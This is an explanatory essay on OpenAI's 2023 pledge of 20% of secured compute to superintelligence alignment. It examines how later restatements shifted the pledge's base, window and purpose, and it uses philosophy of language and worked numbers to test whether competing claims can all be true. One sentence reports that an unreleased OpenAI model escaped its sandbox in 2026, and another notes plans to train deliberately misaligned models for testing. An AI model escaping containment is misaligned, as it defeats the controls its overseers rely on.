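# How AI companies and their critics can both be truthful about safety compute and safety staff

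## OpenAI's 20% pledge and the dispute over it

AI companies tend to describe their safety work by how much computing power and how many staff they give it. Outsiders can rarely check either figure, and departing employees have often disputed both. The best-known dispute is over OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year OpenAI had closed the team at the centre of that work, and people who knew the team told a reporter that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI responded that it was keeping the pledge.

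### What compute is and how companies count it

People in the field call computing power "compute". It is used to train AI models, study them and run them for users. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits a huge body of examples, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Most of it runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that engineers first designed for video games and that perform thousands of calculations at once. Chips are no use on their own, and OpenAI's letter on what it calls strategic compute lists data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators alongside the specialised chips.

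At any given moment a company has a fixed number of working chips, so GPUs assigned to one team are unavailable to the others. New capacity is slow to arrive because it requires more chips, buildings and electricity. Managers therefore have to ration what they have. In 2024 OpenAI's leadership did this through a compute budget that it reassessed every quarter, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), an article for Fortune. Product teams need GPUs to serve paying users, researchers working on the next model need them for training, and safety researchers need them because much of their work consists of training models and testing how those models behave.

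OpenAI made the trade-off between training and safety unusually visible in August 2026. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, the company paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). A day later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that the company estimated its new monitoring would take about 20% extra compute. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

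The simplest way to measure compute is to count chips, but that leaves out how long a team uses them. GPU-hours include time. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for 30 days make 720,000 GPU-hours. But some chips are several times faster than others, and an hour on any of them counts the same. Researchers who want to correct for speed count the arithmetic operations a chip performs, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

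Big supply deals are usually stated in still other units, such as dollars or electrical power. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to OpenAI, listed the company's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. Converting those figures into FLOP requires knowing which chips the suppliers will install, what each costs to rent or run, and how many hours a day it is in use.

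OpenAI's July 2023 pledge did not specify a unit for its 20%, and a safety team's percentage of compute can depend on the unit. A company might have 10,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones, with each new chip three times as fast and twice as expensive as an old one. If it gives its safety team 4,000 of the old chips and runs every chip around the clock, it can correctly say that the team has 20% of the chips, 20% of the GPU-hours, about 13% of the fleet by price, or 10% by FLOP.

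### From the announcement to the New Yorker investigation

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike presented the pledge in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike was its head of alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. They would co-lead a new Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. They also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to test whether their methods would detect them.

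The pledge appears twice in the announcement. In the summary at the top, Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they again pledged 20% of the compute "secured to date", but added a period, "over the next four years", and specified the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected "many teams to contribute". They also distinguished the team's work from OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

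Leike himself used a shorter version on Twitter that week, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted his post just after giving the full wording.

That November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever, a board member, voting in favor. The staff rebelled, the company took Altman back, and Sutskever stepped down from the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never returned to work and had no further part in running the team. Five of them said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this, while one said the trouble had been there from the start. The team kept publishing, and in December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one.

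Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures on 14 May 2024. Leike wrote only "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported the next day. He explained his reasons on Friday 17 May in a thread on X, which CNN (2024) and Kahn both quoted. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" until the disagreement "reached a breaking point". Over the past few months, his team had been "sailing against the wind". "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote, and it was "getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". None of these lines mentions the pledge or gives a percentage. Leike's complaint that compute was sometimes scarce is a weaker claim than an accusation that OpenAI broke its promise, and it is harder to refute.

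After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it had folded them into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to this arrangement but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether it would give safety enough priority. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's thread by publicly thanking him and setting out an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

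On 21 May 2024, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its commitment, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, yet by their account the leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. One of them added that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20% or how to spread it over the four years.

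All of these people spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs and others for fear of losing their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take those shares back from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and promised to change the paperwork. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot weigh them one by one, but six people gave the same account of the shortfall, and it fits what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so his article contains no competing figure.

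Two months later, five senators sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. Their U.S. Senate letter (2024), dated 22 July and signed by Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, requested answers by 13 August. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage. Their footnote cites both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article, but they left out the phrase "secured to date", so they were asking about OpenAI's computing resources in general rather than only those it had secured when it made the pledge.

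OpenAI replied on Wednesday 31 July in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the company had promised the year before to give AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. He said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. His passage on the pledge includes no end date and no figure for compute already used. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, omitting "at least" and "had secured".

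Altman followed on 1 August with a post on X, which NDTV reproduced. He began "as we said last july" and restated the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* described the pledge as a plan to allocate "up to 20%", although the same page includes Altman's post, which says "at least".

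On 6 April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the same day. According to Tech Brew's summary, Farrow and Marantz reported that the Superalignment team had received only around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

### The pledge and its restatements side by side

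Two terms make the versions easier to compare. The base of a percentage is the total from which it is calculated, such as all compute secured by July 2023. The window is the period over which a company promises or counts a resource. The table compares the other versions with the sentence in the body of the announcement, which is the fullest, and shows what each one kept, dropped, changed or added.

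| Version | Base | Window | Purpose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, body (5 July 2023) | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | "over the next four years" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | None in this sentence; "many teams" in the next |
| Announcement, summary (5 July 2023) | Kept | Dropped; "within four years" is the deadline for solving the problem | Shortened to "this effort" | Added: "a new team", earlier in the same sentence |
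| Leike's post (July 2023) | Cut to "20% of compute" | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Senators (22 July 2024) | Changed to "20 percent of its computing resources" | Dropped | Widened to "research on AI safety" | None |
| OpenAI's reply (31 July 2024) | "At least" added; "we had secured" kept; "to date" dropped | Loosened to "a multi-year period" | Widened to "AI safety" | Added: efforts "across our company" |
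| Bloomberg on the reply | Changed to "20% of its computing resources" | Loosened to "over multiple years" | Widened to "safety-related research" | None |
| Altman's post (1 August 2024) | "At least" added; "secured to date" dropped | Dropped | Widened to "safety efforts" | Added: "across the entire company" |
| Windows Central on the post | "Up to" added; "secured to date" dropped | Dropped | Changed to "safety processes" | Added: "across its tech stack" |

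Every 2024 version in the table omits the four-year window. Only OpenAI's reply among them still ties the percentage to compute the company had secured when it made the promise. The others apply it to OpenAI's computing resources in general, which grow as the company buys more. The purpose also changed from superintelligence alignment, a specific research problem, to safety in general. The most blatant change is from "at least" to "up to", which turns a minimum into a maximum, so a company that promises up to 20% can keep its word by giving 1%.

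Critics have also departed from the announcement's wording, in a different direction. The sentence in the body of the announcement names no team, yet Kahn's sources spoke of a commitment to provide the Superalignment team with 20%, and Tech Brew described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for that team. The summary gives this reading some support, because Sutskever and Leike put the new team and the 20% in one sentence there, and a reader could easily take "this effort" to mean the team. The line about many teams gives Kwon's version some support as well. But his word "always" is a claim about what OpenAI intended in July 2023, which the wording of the announcement cannot settle.

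By the summer of 2024, there were two public statements about the pledge that, taken at face value, could not both be true. Half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team said that OpenAI had never kept the pledge. Ten weeks later, OpenAI told five senators that it was still upholding it.

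## How two accurate statements can seem to contradict each other

OpenAI and the people who knew its Superalignment team contradicted each other only if both were talking about the same compute, the same work and the same period. Aristotle made the same point in *On Sophistical Refutations*, where he wrote that to refute a claim one must deny it "in the same respect and relation and manner and time" as the other person asserted it. Two is double one but not double three, so calling it both "double" and "not double" is not a contradiction. Similarly, 2,000 GPUs are 20% of 10,000 and 2% of 100,000.

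### Three faults of wording

Philosophers of language distinguish several ways wording can leave a claim open, and three matter here. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary, like "bald", since nobody can say at how many hairs baldness begins. A phrase is underspecified if its meaning is clear but it leaves out a detail. If a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he is going to visit one of his sisters, his listeners understand him but don't know which city he will visit.

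Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, made the differences exact by inventing three meanings of "nice" for whole numbers. Under the first, numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. This definition is vague because it has too little meaning to settle 13, 14 and 15. The second is ambiguous because it has two rival definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", and 15 is nice only under the latter. The third, "above 15", is precise, but someone who hears only that a number is nice still doesn't know whether it is 16 or 16 million.

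The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses "child" as an example of a word that is ambiguous, vague and general at once. The word can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring, the second meaning has no exact upper age, and it doesn't distinguish boys from girls. "We give safety a fifth of our compute" is at least as loose. "Give" might mean reserving chips or running them, "safety" has borderline cases, and "our compute" lacks a date.

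A speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning she had in mind, and an underspecified phrase by adding the missing detail. She has less freedom with a vague word, because she can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. She can set a cut-off for a special purpose, and she doesn't have to defend it if she admits that it departs from ordinary usage, but she is then giving the word a new definition. So when a company explains which date it meant by "our compute", it may just be reporting what it had in mind. But if it later gives "safety" an exact boundary, it is redefining the word, and critics can reasonably object if it claims that the word meant this all along.

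### What a complete claim contains

Missing details are easy to overlook because listeners fill them in. The researchers Gigerenzer and Galesic described how people who hear the same forecast, a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, disagree about what the 30% refers to. Most people in Berlin think it will rain for 30% of the day, while others there think it will rain in 30% of the region. Most people in New York think it will rain on 30% of the days with that forecast.

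Before anyone can check a claim about a share of compute, it has to take roughly this form:

> the amount of resource R that a company promised to group G, or allocated to it, or that G used, for purpose P, in window T, measured in unit M, divided by base B

The base needs a date or period of its own and must use the same unit as the amount being divided by it. This invented claim includes every detail: "From January to December 2030, our alignment team used 1.752 million GPU-hours for experiments on deceptive behaviour in AI models, out of the 87.6 million GPU-hours that our chips could have supplied that year." The share is 2%, and an auditor with the company's usage records could confirm or refute the claim. The same form works for staff, with working time as R and full-time equivalents as M (two half-time people make one).

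Two claims directly contradict each other only if they match in group, purpose, time window, unit and base (the total from which a percentage is taken). "The alignment team used 2%" is compatible with "the whole company used 12% for safety" because the group differs and the purpose probably does too. Claims about different groups can still conflict through what they imply. If the alignment team used 2% for safety, the whole company used at least 2% for safety, which contradicts a claim that it used only 1% over the same window, in the same unit and from the same base.

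Many disputes disappear once both sides specify what they mean. Philosophers call these verbal disputes. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a famous example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

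Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they can't say "planet". In a dispute over safety compute, one can ban the word "safety" and ask how many GPU-hours a particular team used between two dates. If the two sides give different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. A dispute can also be partly verbal and partly about facts.

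Little depends on whether the man goes round the squirrel, but Chalmers points out that words matter when someone has made a contract or a promise. Even if OpenAI and its critics agreed on how many GPU-hours went to safety, they could still disagree about what the company had promised, and that disagreement would be worth settling.

### True on all readings, on none or on some

A reading is one exact meaning that a loosely worded claim can have. A reader can test such a claim by listing the readings its full text allows and checking whether it is true on all of them, false on all of them, or true on some and false on others. Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* sets out these three possibilities for ambiguous sentences. Lewis thought that, strictly speaking, only the separate meanings of an ambiguous sentence are true or false, not the sentence itself.

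The idea behind the test comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague language that Fine defended. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if every acceptable way of making it precise makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise neither. A sentence made of vague words can therefore still be false. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is true on some ways of drawing the line and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false wherever one draws the line, because no single line puts the blob on both sides.

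Suppose the company in the 2030 example has 10,000 identical GPUs. They could supply 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, but they ran only 80% of the time, for a total of 70.08 million. The alignment team used 1.752 million GPU-hours, testing models before release used 4.38 million, and running the filters that screen users' requests used another 4.38 million. The company announces, "Last year we used at least 20% of our GPU-hours for safety." If "safety" has three possible meanings and "our GPU-hours" has two, the announcement has six readings.

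| What counts as safety | Share of the hours the chips could have supplied | Share of the hours the chips actually ran |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment team only | 2% | 2.5% |
| Plus testing before release | 7% | 8.75% |
| Plus filters | 12% | 15% |

The company's wording was loose, but the figure doesn't reach 20% on any of the six readings, so the announcement is false on all of them. "At least 10%" would have been true on two readings, and "at least 2%" on all six. When a claim is true on two of the six readings, it matters which two they are, and the claim is not one-third true or one-third likely to be true.

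A vague word has endlessly many possible readings, but checking the narrowest and broadest is usually enough. Broadening the meaning of "safety" can only increase the compute counted as safety work, so a claim of "at least 20%" is true on every reading if the lowest figure reaches 20%, and false on every reading if the highest falls short. Lewis similarly argues that, for basic logic, it's enough to clarify a word until each claim is true on every remaining reading or false on every one. A reader can therefore reject the company's 20% without deciding whether filters are safety work.

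A speaker must also use a word in the same sense throughout an argument. Lewis describes the mistake of accepting two premises that use a word in different senses, then drawing a conclusion from both. The invented company would make this mistake if it said "we promised safety at least a tenth of our compute, and safety got it", but meant the alignment team by the first "safety" and everything including the filters by the second.

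### Who decides which readings count

The main objection to the test is that someone has to decide which readings are allowed. Suppose the company replies that it also spent 8.76 million GPU-hours making its chatbot's answers more accurate, and that this is safety work because wrong answers are dangerous. Counting those hours would raise the total to 22% of the hours the chips could have supplied, or 27.5% of the hours they ran, and the announcement would be true on two readings. Without limits on which readings are allowed, a company could add readings until almost any claim counted as true, or a critic could exclude them until it counted as false.

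Supervaluationism doesn't remove this difficulty. Fine treats the notion of an admissible way of making words precise as "primitive", meaning he doesn't define it in simpler terms, and he allows that "admissible" may itself be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ambiguity similarly counts only "legitimate" interpretations, and its author says he uses the word as a cover term.

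Still, the surrounding text rules out many readings. If the company had listed accuracy under product development in its announcement, it couldn't count accuracy as safety a year later. OpenAI drew this kind of distinction in its 2023 announcement, between the new team's work and existing work on current models.

What the audience is known to understand also limits the choice. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a man orders filet mignon without saying whether he wants it cooked. He can fairly complain if it comes raw in a restaurant but not at a butcher's, because what both people know about the setting supplies the missing detail. Philosophers call such shared assumptions common ground, and *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground* (Miller, 2023) uses the notion to identify which disputes are merely verbal. For a public pledge, the relevant understanding is the one informed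 readers had when the company made it. A definition the company publishes later helps only if those readers could already have understood the words that way.

Some doubtful readings remain, and it makes sense to run the test both with and without them. If the result is the same, whether to allow them doesn't matter. If it changes, the two sides have at least found exactly where they disagree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness attributes a more technical objection to Tye. An ambiguous statement isn't true just because it would be true on each of its meanings, since the speaker hasn't yet settled on one. This may well be right about truth, but it does little to weaken the test. If a claim about compute holds on every allowed reading, a reader who picks any one of them ends up with a true belief about the compute. She might still draw a false conclusion from it, but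 that is a separate question about literally true statements that deceive.

### What staff and executives can each see

Honest people inside one company can interpret the same claim differently because they see different parts of the company. A researcher on a safety team knows roughly how many GPUs her team has, how long its jobs wait, and which of its requests managers turn down. This is good evidence about what her team received, but she seldom knows the company's total, which depends on supply contracts and what every other department runs. She may also be unaware of work elsewhere that the company counts as safety.

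Executives, by contrast, know the total, or can ask for it, and they see every team's budget. But they may know little about how long a researcher's jobs sit in the queue. They may also decide which projects count as safety. If so, they could choose a generous definition, and they have an obvious motive to do so. Even then, an executive can quote the figure in good faith, because the projects counted as safety add up to it.

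In the invented company, a researcher can truthfully say that safety got 2% while the head of finance truthfully says 12%, because each uses the meaning of "safety" that fits the figures they see. The announcement of 20% can't be explained this way, since the people who made it could see all the figures.

Staff can refute a claim about their own team's share of compute without knowing the company's exact total. If a team has 200 GPUs and its members know that another group is training a model on 4,000, the team has less than 5% of the company's chips, however many others the company has. That would refute a statement that the team has 20%, but not a statement that safety work across the company has 20%, because the team can't see the rest of that work.

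The same limits apply to the people who told Kahn that the Superalignment team never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They knew the team, but several of them may have had only a rough idea of the total. That may have been enough. If the team had received 20%, these sources would have had to overestimate the total tenfold to put its share at 2%, the upper end of what the New Yorker later reported. They were probably less able to judge how much compute other teams were using for safety, which OpenAI's reply to the senators depends on.

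## 20% of what, and by when

The fullest version of OpenAI's pledge was "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, or how it meant to spread a fifth of it over the four years. Readers would need both facts to convert the pledge into GPU-hours. For a company that triples its compute every year, the pledge could amount to 0.5% of its compute over the period under one interpretation and 20% under another.

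### What OpenAI had secured

A company can own chips, rent them from a cloud provider, or sign a contract for chips that a supplier will install later. For OpenAI, rented chips must count. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described a policy of "partnering rather than owning" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and wrote that three years earlier the company had relied on a single compute provider. It is unclear whether chips on order count too.

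Two weeks after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked Leike a sceptical listener's question about the 20%. Leike replied that the figure covered "everything we have access to right now" plus everything for which OpenAI had placed purchase orders. This is the best evidence there is on what "secured" meant, because Leike co-wrote the announcement and was speaking long before anyone had accused OpenAI of breaking the pledge. But someone who read only the announcement could easily have taken "secured" to mean compute that OpenAI could already use.

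Including orders can make the base much larger. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, OpenAI should get access to the first of it in the first half of 2027 and to all of it by early 2028. If such a contract counts as a purchase order, OpenAI secured all 457 megawatts before it could use any of them. Warren's list of OpenAI's commitments includes 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, more than five times the roughly 1.9 gigawatts that Friar gave as the company's compute for 2025. Leike gave no figure for the orders of July 2023, so the difference may have been much smaller then.

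Even Leike's definition leaves some doubt about which compute counts. Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital in tranches as demand appears and builds flexibility into its contracts. A deal announced at 10 gigawatts may therefore oblige OpenAI to buy only the first part. A purchase order is normally a firm order, so later parts that OpenAI could still decline presumably fall outside what Leike meant, but someone would have to read the contracts to be sure.

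### Whether future compute was included

In the pledge, "to date" fixes the base at July 2023, but the grammar doesn't settle what "over the next four years" modifies. It may say when OpenAI would dedicate the compute. It may also describe the compute itself, in which case the base is whatever OpenAI had already arranged to receive over the next four years. Leike's remark about purchase orders makes this second reading less strange than it first looks.

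Journalists interpreted the sentence both ways that same month. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", under a headline about a fifth of the company's compute power. Its readers would probably have expected the amount to grow with the company.

Wiblin told Leike that some listeners had also pointed out that a fifth of the compute secured so far might end up small next to all the compute OpenAI would have later, and asked him to clarify. Leike gave his definition of "secured" and said that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge exceeded by "a lot more" than three times. He didn't say that the 20% would grow. Wiblin then asked what would happen if the project used up its 20%, and Leike said he was pretty confident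 that a good plan would win it more. Both men treated the 20% as a fixed amount that could run out. Yet in his recorded introduction to the same episode, Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI would be giving over 20% of its computational resources, leaving out "secured so far" even though he had just discussed it with Leike.

### Four readings

Kahn's source, the one who said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, gave three examples of what it might have meant. It could have been 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with "the bulk of the commitment in the fourth year". The first of these still leaves open whether the 20% is of the July 2023 compute or of whatever OpenAI has that year. Separating those two gives four readings:

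- **A, a fixed reservation:** OpenAI sets aside 20% of its July 2023 capacity and keeps it set aside for all four years.
- **B, a slow drip:** OpenAI gives 5% of its July 2023 capacity in each of the four years.
- **C, late delivery:** OpenAI gives the same total as under A, but most of it in the fourth year.
- **D, a moving share:** OpenAI gives 20% of whatever compute it has in each year.

An invented example shows how much these differ. A company's July 2023 capacity can do 100 units of work in a year, and its capacity triples each year after that, so it has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 in all. In the late-delivery case, it gives 1% of its compute in each of the first three years and whatever it still owes in the fourth.

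| Year | All compute | A: fixed reservation | B: slow drip | C: late delivery | D: moving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 3 (1%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 67 (2.5%) | 540 (20%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

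Under the fixed reservation, the company gives up a fifth of its compute at the start and less than a hundredth by the fourth year. Over the whole period, the 20% comes to 2% of its compute. The moving share takes ten times as much compute as the fixed reservation and forty times as much as the slow drip.

The dollar amounts differ just as much. The New Yorker valued the pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #16* (2026), which quotes the magazine's investigation at length. If that estimate assumes a fixed reservation, at the same price per unit of compute the slow drip would be worth about $250 million and the moving share about $10 billion.

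Delivering late takes only a small share of a growing company's compute. The company could give nothing for three years and then 80 units in the fourth, which would be 3% of that year's compute. It could also give 2% of its compute every year, or 2, 6, 18 and 54 units, for the same total of 80. So a company that promised 20% on these terms could have kept its promise in full without giving more than 2% in any year.

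Kahn's source may have meant an even smaller total. Giving 5% a year for four years adds up to 20%. If the version with the bulk in the fourth year was also supposed to add up to 20%, the total is 20 units, not 80. In the example, the company would then have only 7 units left to give in year four, about 0.3% of that year's compute. The table uses the larger total because it would require OpenAI to give more.

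So far, the base has been only the 100 units. Under Leike's definition, it would also include compute on order. Suppose that by July 2023 the company had ordered everything it would add in year two. Its base is then 300 units, of which only 100 are running in the first year. If the company reserves a fifth of this base as it arrives, it sets aside 20 units in year one and 60 in each later year. The total is 200 units, or 5% of the company's compute over the period. That is two and a half times the 80 units in the table, and the only difference is that "secured" now includes orders.

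### Which readings fit the words

The moving share fits the original wording worst. "Secured to date" would be pointless if the base kept growing, and Leike didn't defend the pledge that way when Wiblin gave him the chance. The moving share fits the US Senate letter and Altman's post of August 2024 much better, because both leave out "secured to date". Read alone, Altman's post would commit OpenAI to about ten times as much compute as the fixed reservation in the example. But he was presenting it as the old promise, so it is hard to hold him to a bigger one. Critics who say that OpenAI owed safety work a fifth of all the compute it has bought since 2023 are relying on his loose wording or other people's.

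The choice between the fixed reservation and the slow drip depends on whether unused compute can be saved for later. If a landlord with 100 flats promises 20% of them to nurses over the next four years, the nurses will expect 20 flats for four years, and five flats would be a breach. If he promises them 20% of a tank of heating oil over the same period, 5% of the tank each year fulfils the promise. Chips are more like flats, because idle GPU hours can't be saved. A prepaid contract for a set amount of cloud computing is more like the oil.

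Even then, the slow drip follows only if the compute OpenAI had secured is counted as a single year's supply. If OpenAI's contracts covered four years of work on the July 2023 capacity, the supply would be 400 units, and a fifth of it would be 80, the same total as the fixed reservation. Getting 20 units requires measuring the supply over one year and the share given to safety over four. Nothing in the announcement suggests that, so the slow drip is a possible but strained reading.

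Late delivery has a different weakness. Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating" the compute, and most people would take the present tense to mean that a good part of it would start to arrive soon. A gradual build-up fits that reading, but three years of very little compute followed by one large delivery fits it poorly. Still, the sentence sets no minimum for any single year, so late delivery doesn't contradict it.

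I therefore think an informed reader in July 2023 would most naturally have understood the text to mean a fixed reservation.

### How fast OpenAI grew

The invented company's growth is close to OpenAI's. Friar put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. It roughly tripled each year and grew 9.5-fold over the two years.

If her 0.2 gigawatts is the base, a fifth is 40 megawatts, which was 6.7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, almost exactly as in the table. If the fifth had instead grown with OpenAI's compute, it would have reached 380 megawatts by 2025, nearly twice what the whole company had in 2023. The TensorWave contract alone is for more than eleven times the 40 megawatts.

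These are rough comparisons. Friar gave figures for calendar years, whereas the pledge runs from July to July, and she didn't say whether her figures are averages or year-end totals. If 0.2 gigawatts was the total at the end of 2023, OpenAI had less than that in July. Her figures also cover only available compute, whereas Leike included compute on order. Because newer chips generally do more arithmetic with the same power, OpenAI's compute probably grew faster in FLOP than in gigawatts, and a reservation of 2023 hardware would have shrunk faster as a share of that compute.

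The fixed reservation and the moving share differ only if compute grows. If a company's compute stayed at 100 units a year, each would come to 80 of the 400 units available over four years. If compute doubled every year, the company would have 1,500 units over the same period. The fixed reservation would still be 80 units, or 5.3% of the total, while the moving share would be 300 units, just under four times as large. Anyone who expected slow growth in July 2023 had little reason to care which one OpenAI meant. OpenAI's leaders were placing the orders for compute, so they were better placed than most to see that the difference would matter.

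### Testing the reported 1–2%

Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told The New Yorker that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of "the company's compute", as Mowshowitz quotes the passage. That is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, not of what it had secured by July 2023. The magazine didn't name the four, and some may be among the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn two years earlier, so the two reports aren't necessarily independent.

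The team existed from July 2023 to May 2024, entirely within the first year of the pledge. In the example, 1–2% of that year's compute is 1 to 2 units. The fixed reservation and the moving share both require 20 units in the first year, and the slow drip requires 5. If only the team's own compute counts, OpenAI fell short of all three and provided at most a tenth of what the first two require.

OpenAI was growing during the year, so 2% of its compute came to more than 2% of the July 2023 base, but the difference is too small to make up the shortfall. If capacity grows at a constant percentage rate from 100 to 300 units over the first year, it averages about 182, and 2% of that is about 3.6 units. The slow drip, the least demanding of the three, requires 5. Counting orders as part of the base would widen the shortfall.

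Late delivery is the exception, because it requires no particular amount in the first year. Kahn's source imagined roughly 1–2% of the company's compute for the early years. The four people's figure and OpenAI's claim to be upholding the pledge can both be true if OpenAI meant to deliver late.

They can also both be true if other teams made up the difference, since Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". In the first year, other teams would have had to spend about 18 units on superintelligence alignment to satisfy the fixed reservation, nine times what the team created for that work spent. They would have had to spend only 3 or 4 units to satisfy the slow drip.

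### Whether anyone planned to deliver late

Leike's research plan gave OpenAI a reason to hold compute back. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published three weeks after the announcement, Leike put the end of the four years at mid-2027. He wanted about two years for the open research problems, and hoped to be mostly done with the automated alignment researcher after three and to spend the fourth using it to align much smarter systems. He said the 20% commitment meant his team could count on having compute if they built the automated researcher and needed to run it more. He told Wiblin more bluntly that he didn't think anything they had was ready "to just be run at scale".

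A team with this plan would sensibly use much less compute in its first year than in its fourth. But Leike was describing the research, and he gave no timetable for the compute. Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI's leadership kept refusing his team's requests for more. A company can refuse such requests to save compute for later or to use the chips for something else, and the team can't tell which from the refusal.

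Several things suggest that nobody had such a timetable. Kahn's source said that OpenAI never told the team which version it had promised, though the people running the team had the most need to know. If a large delivery had been due in 2026, Leike could have planned around it, and the executives who turned him down could have pointed to it. Instead, according to Mowshowitz's extracts, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. She would be unlikely to say that about a few per cent of a later year's compute. OpenAI also closed the team ten months into the four years. When five senators asked what steps the company was taking, Kwon could have answered his critics by describing a schedule, but he wrote only of "a multi-year period".

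None of this is proof. Murati may have had the moving share in mind, or may not have foreseen how fast OpenAI would grow, and companies often keep their compute plans secret even when publishing them would help. But people who were there gave the evidence against late delivery, while the only evidence for it is a research plan that it would have suited.

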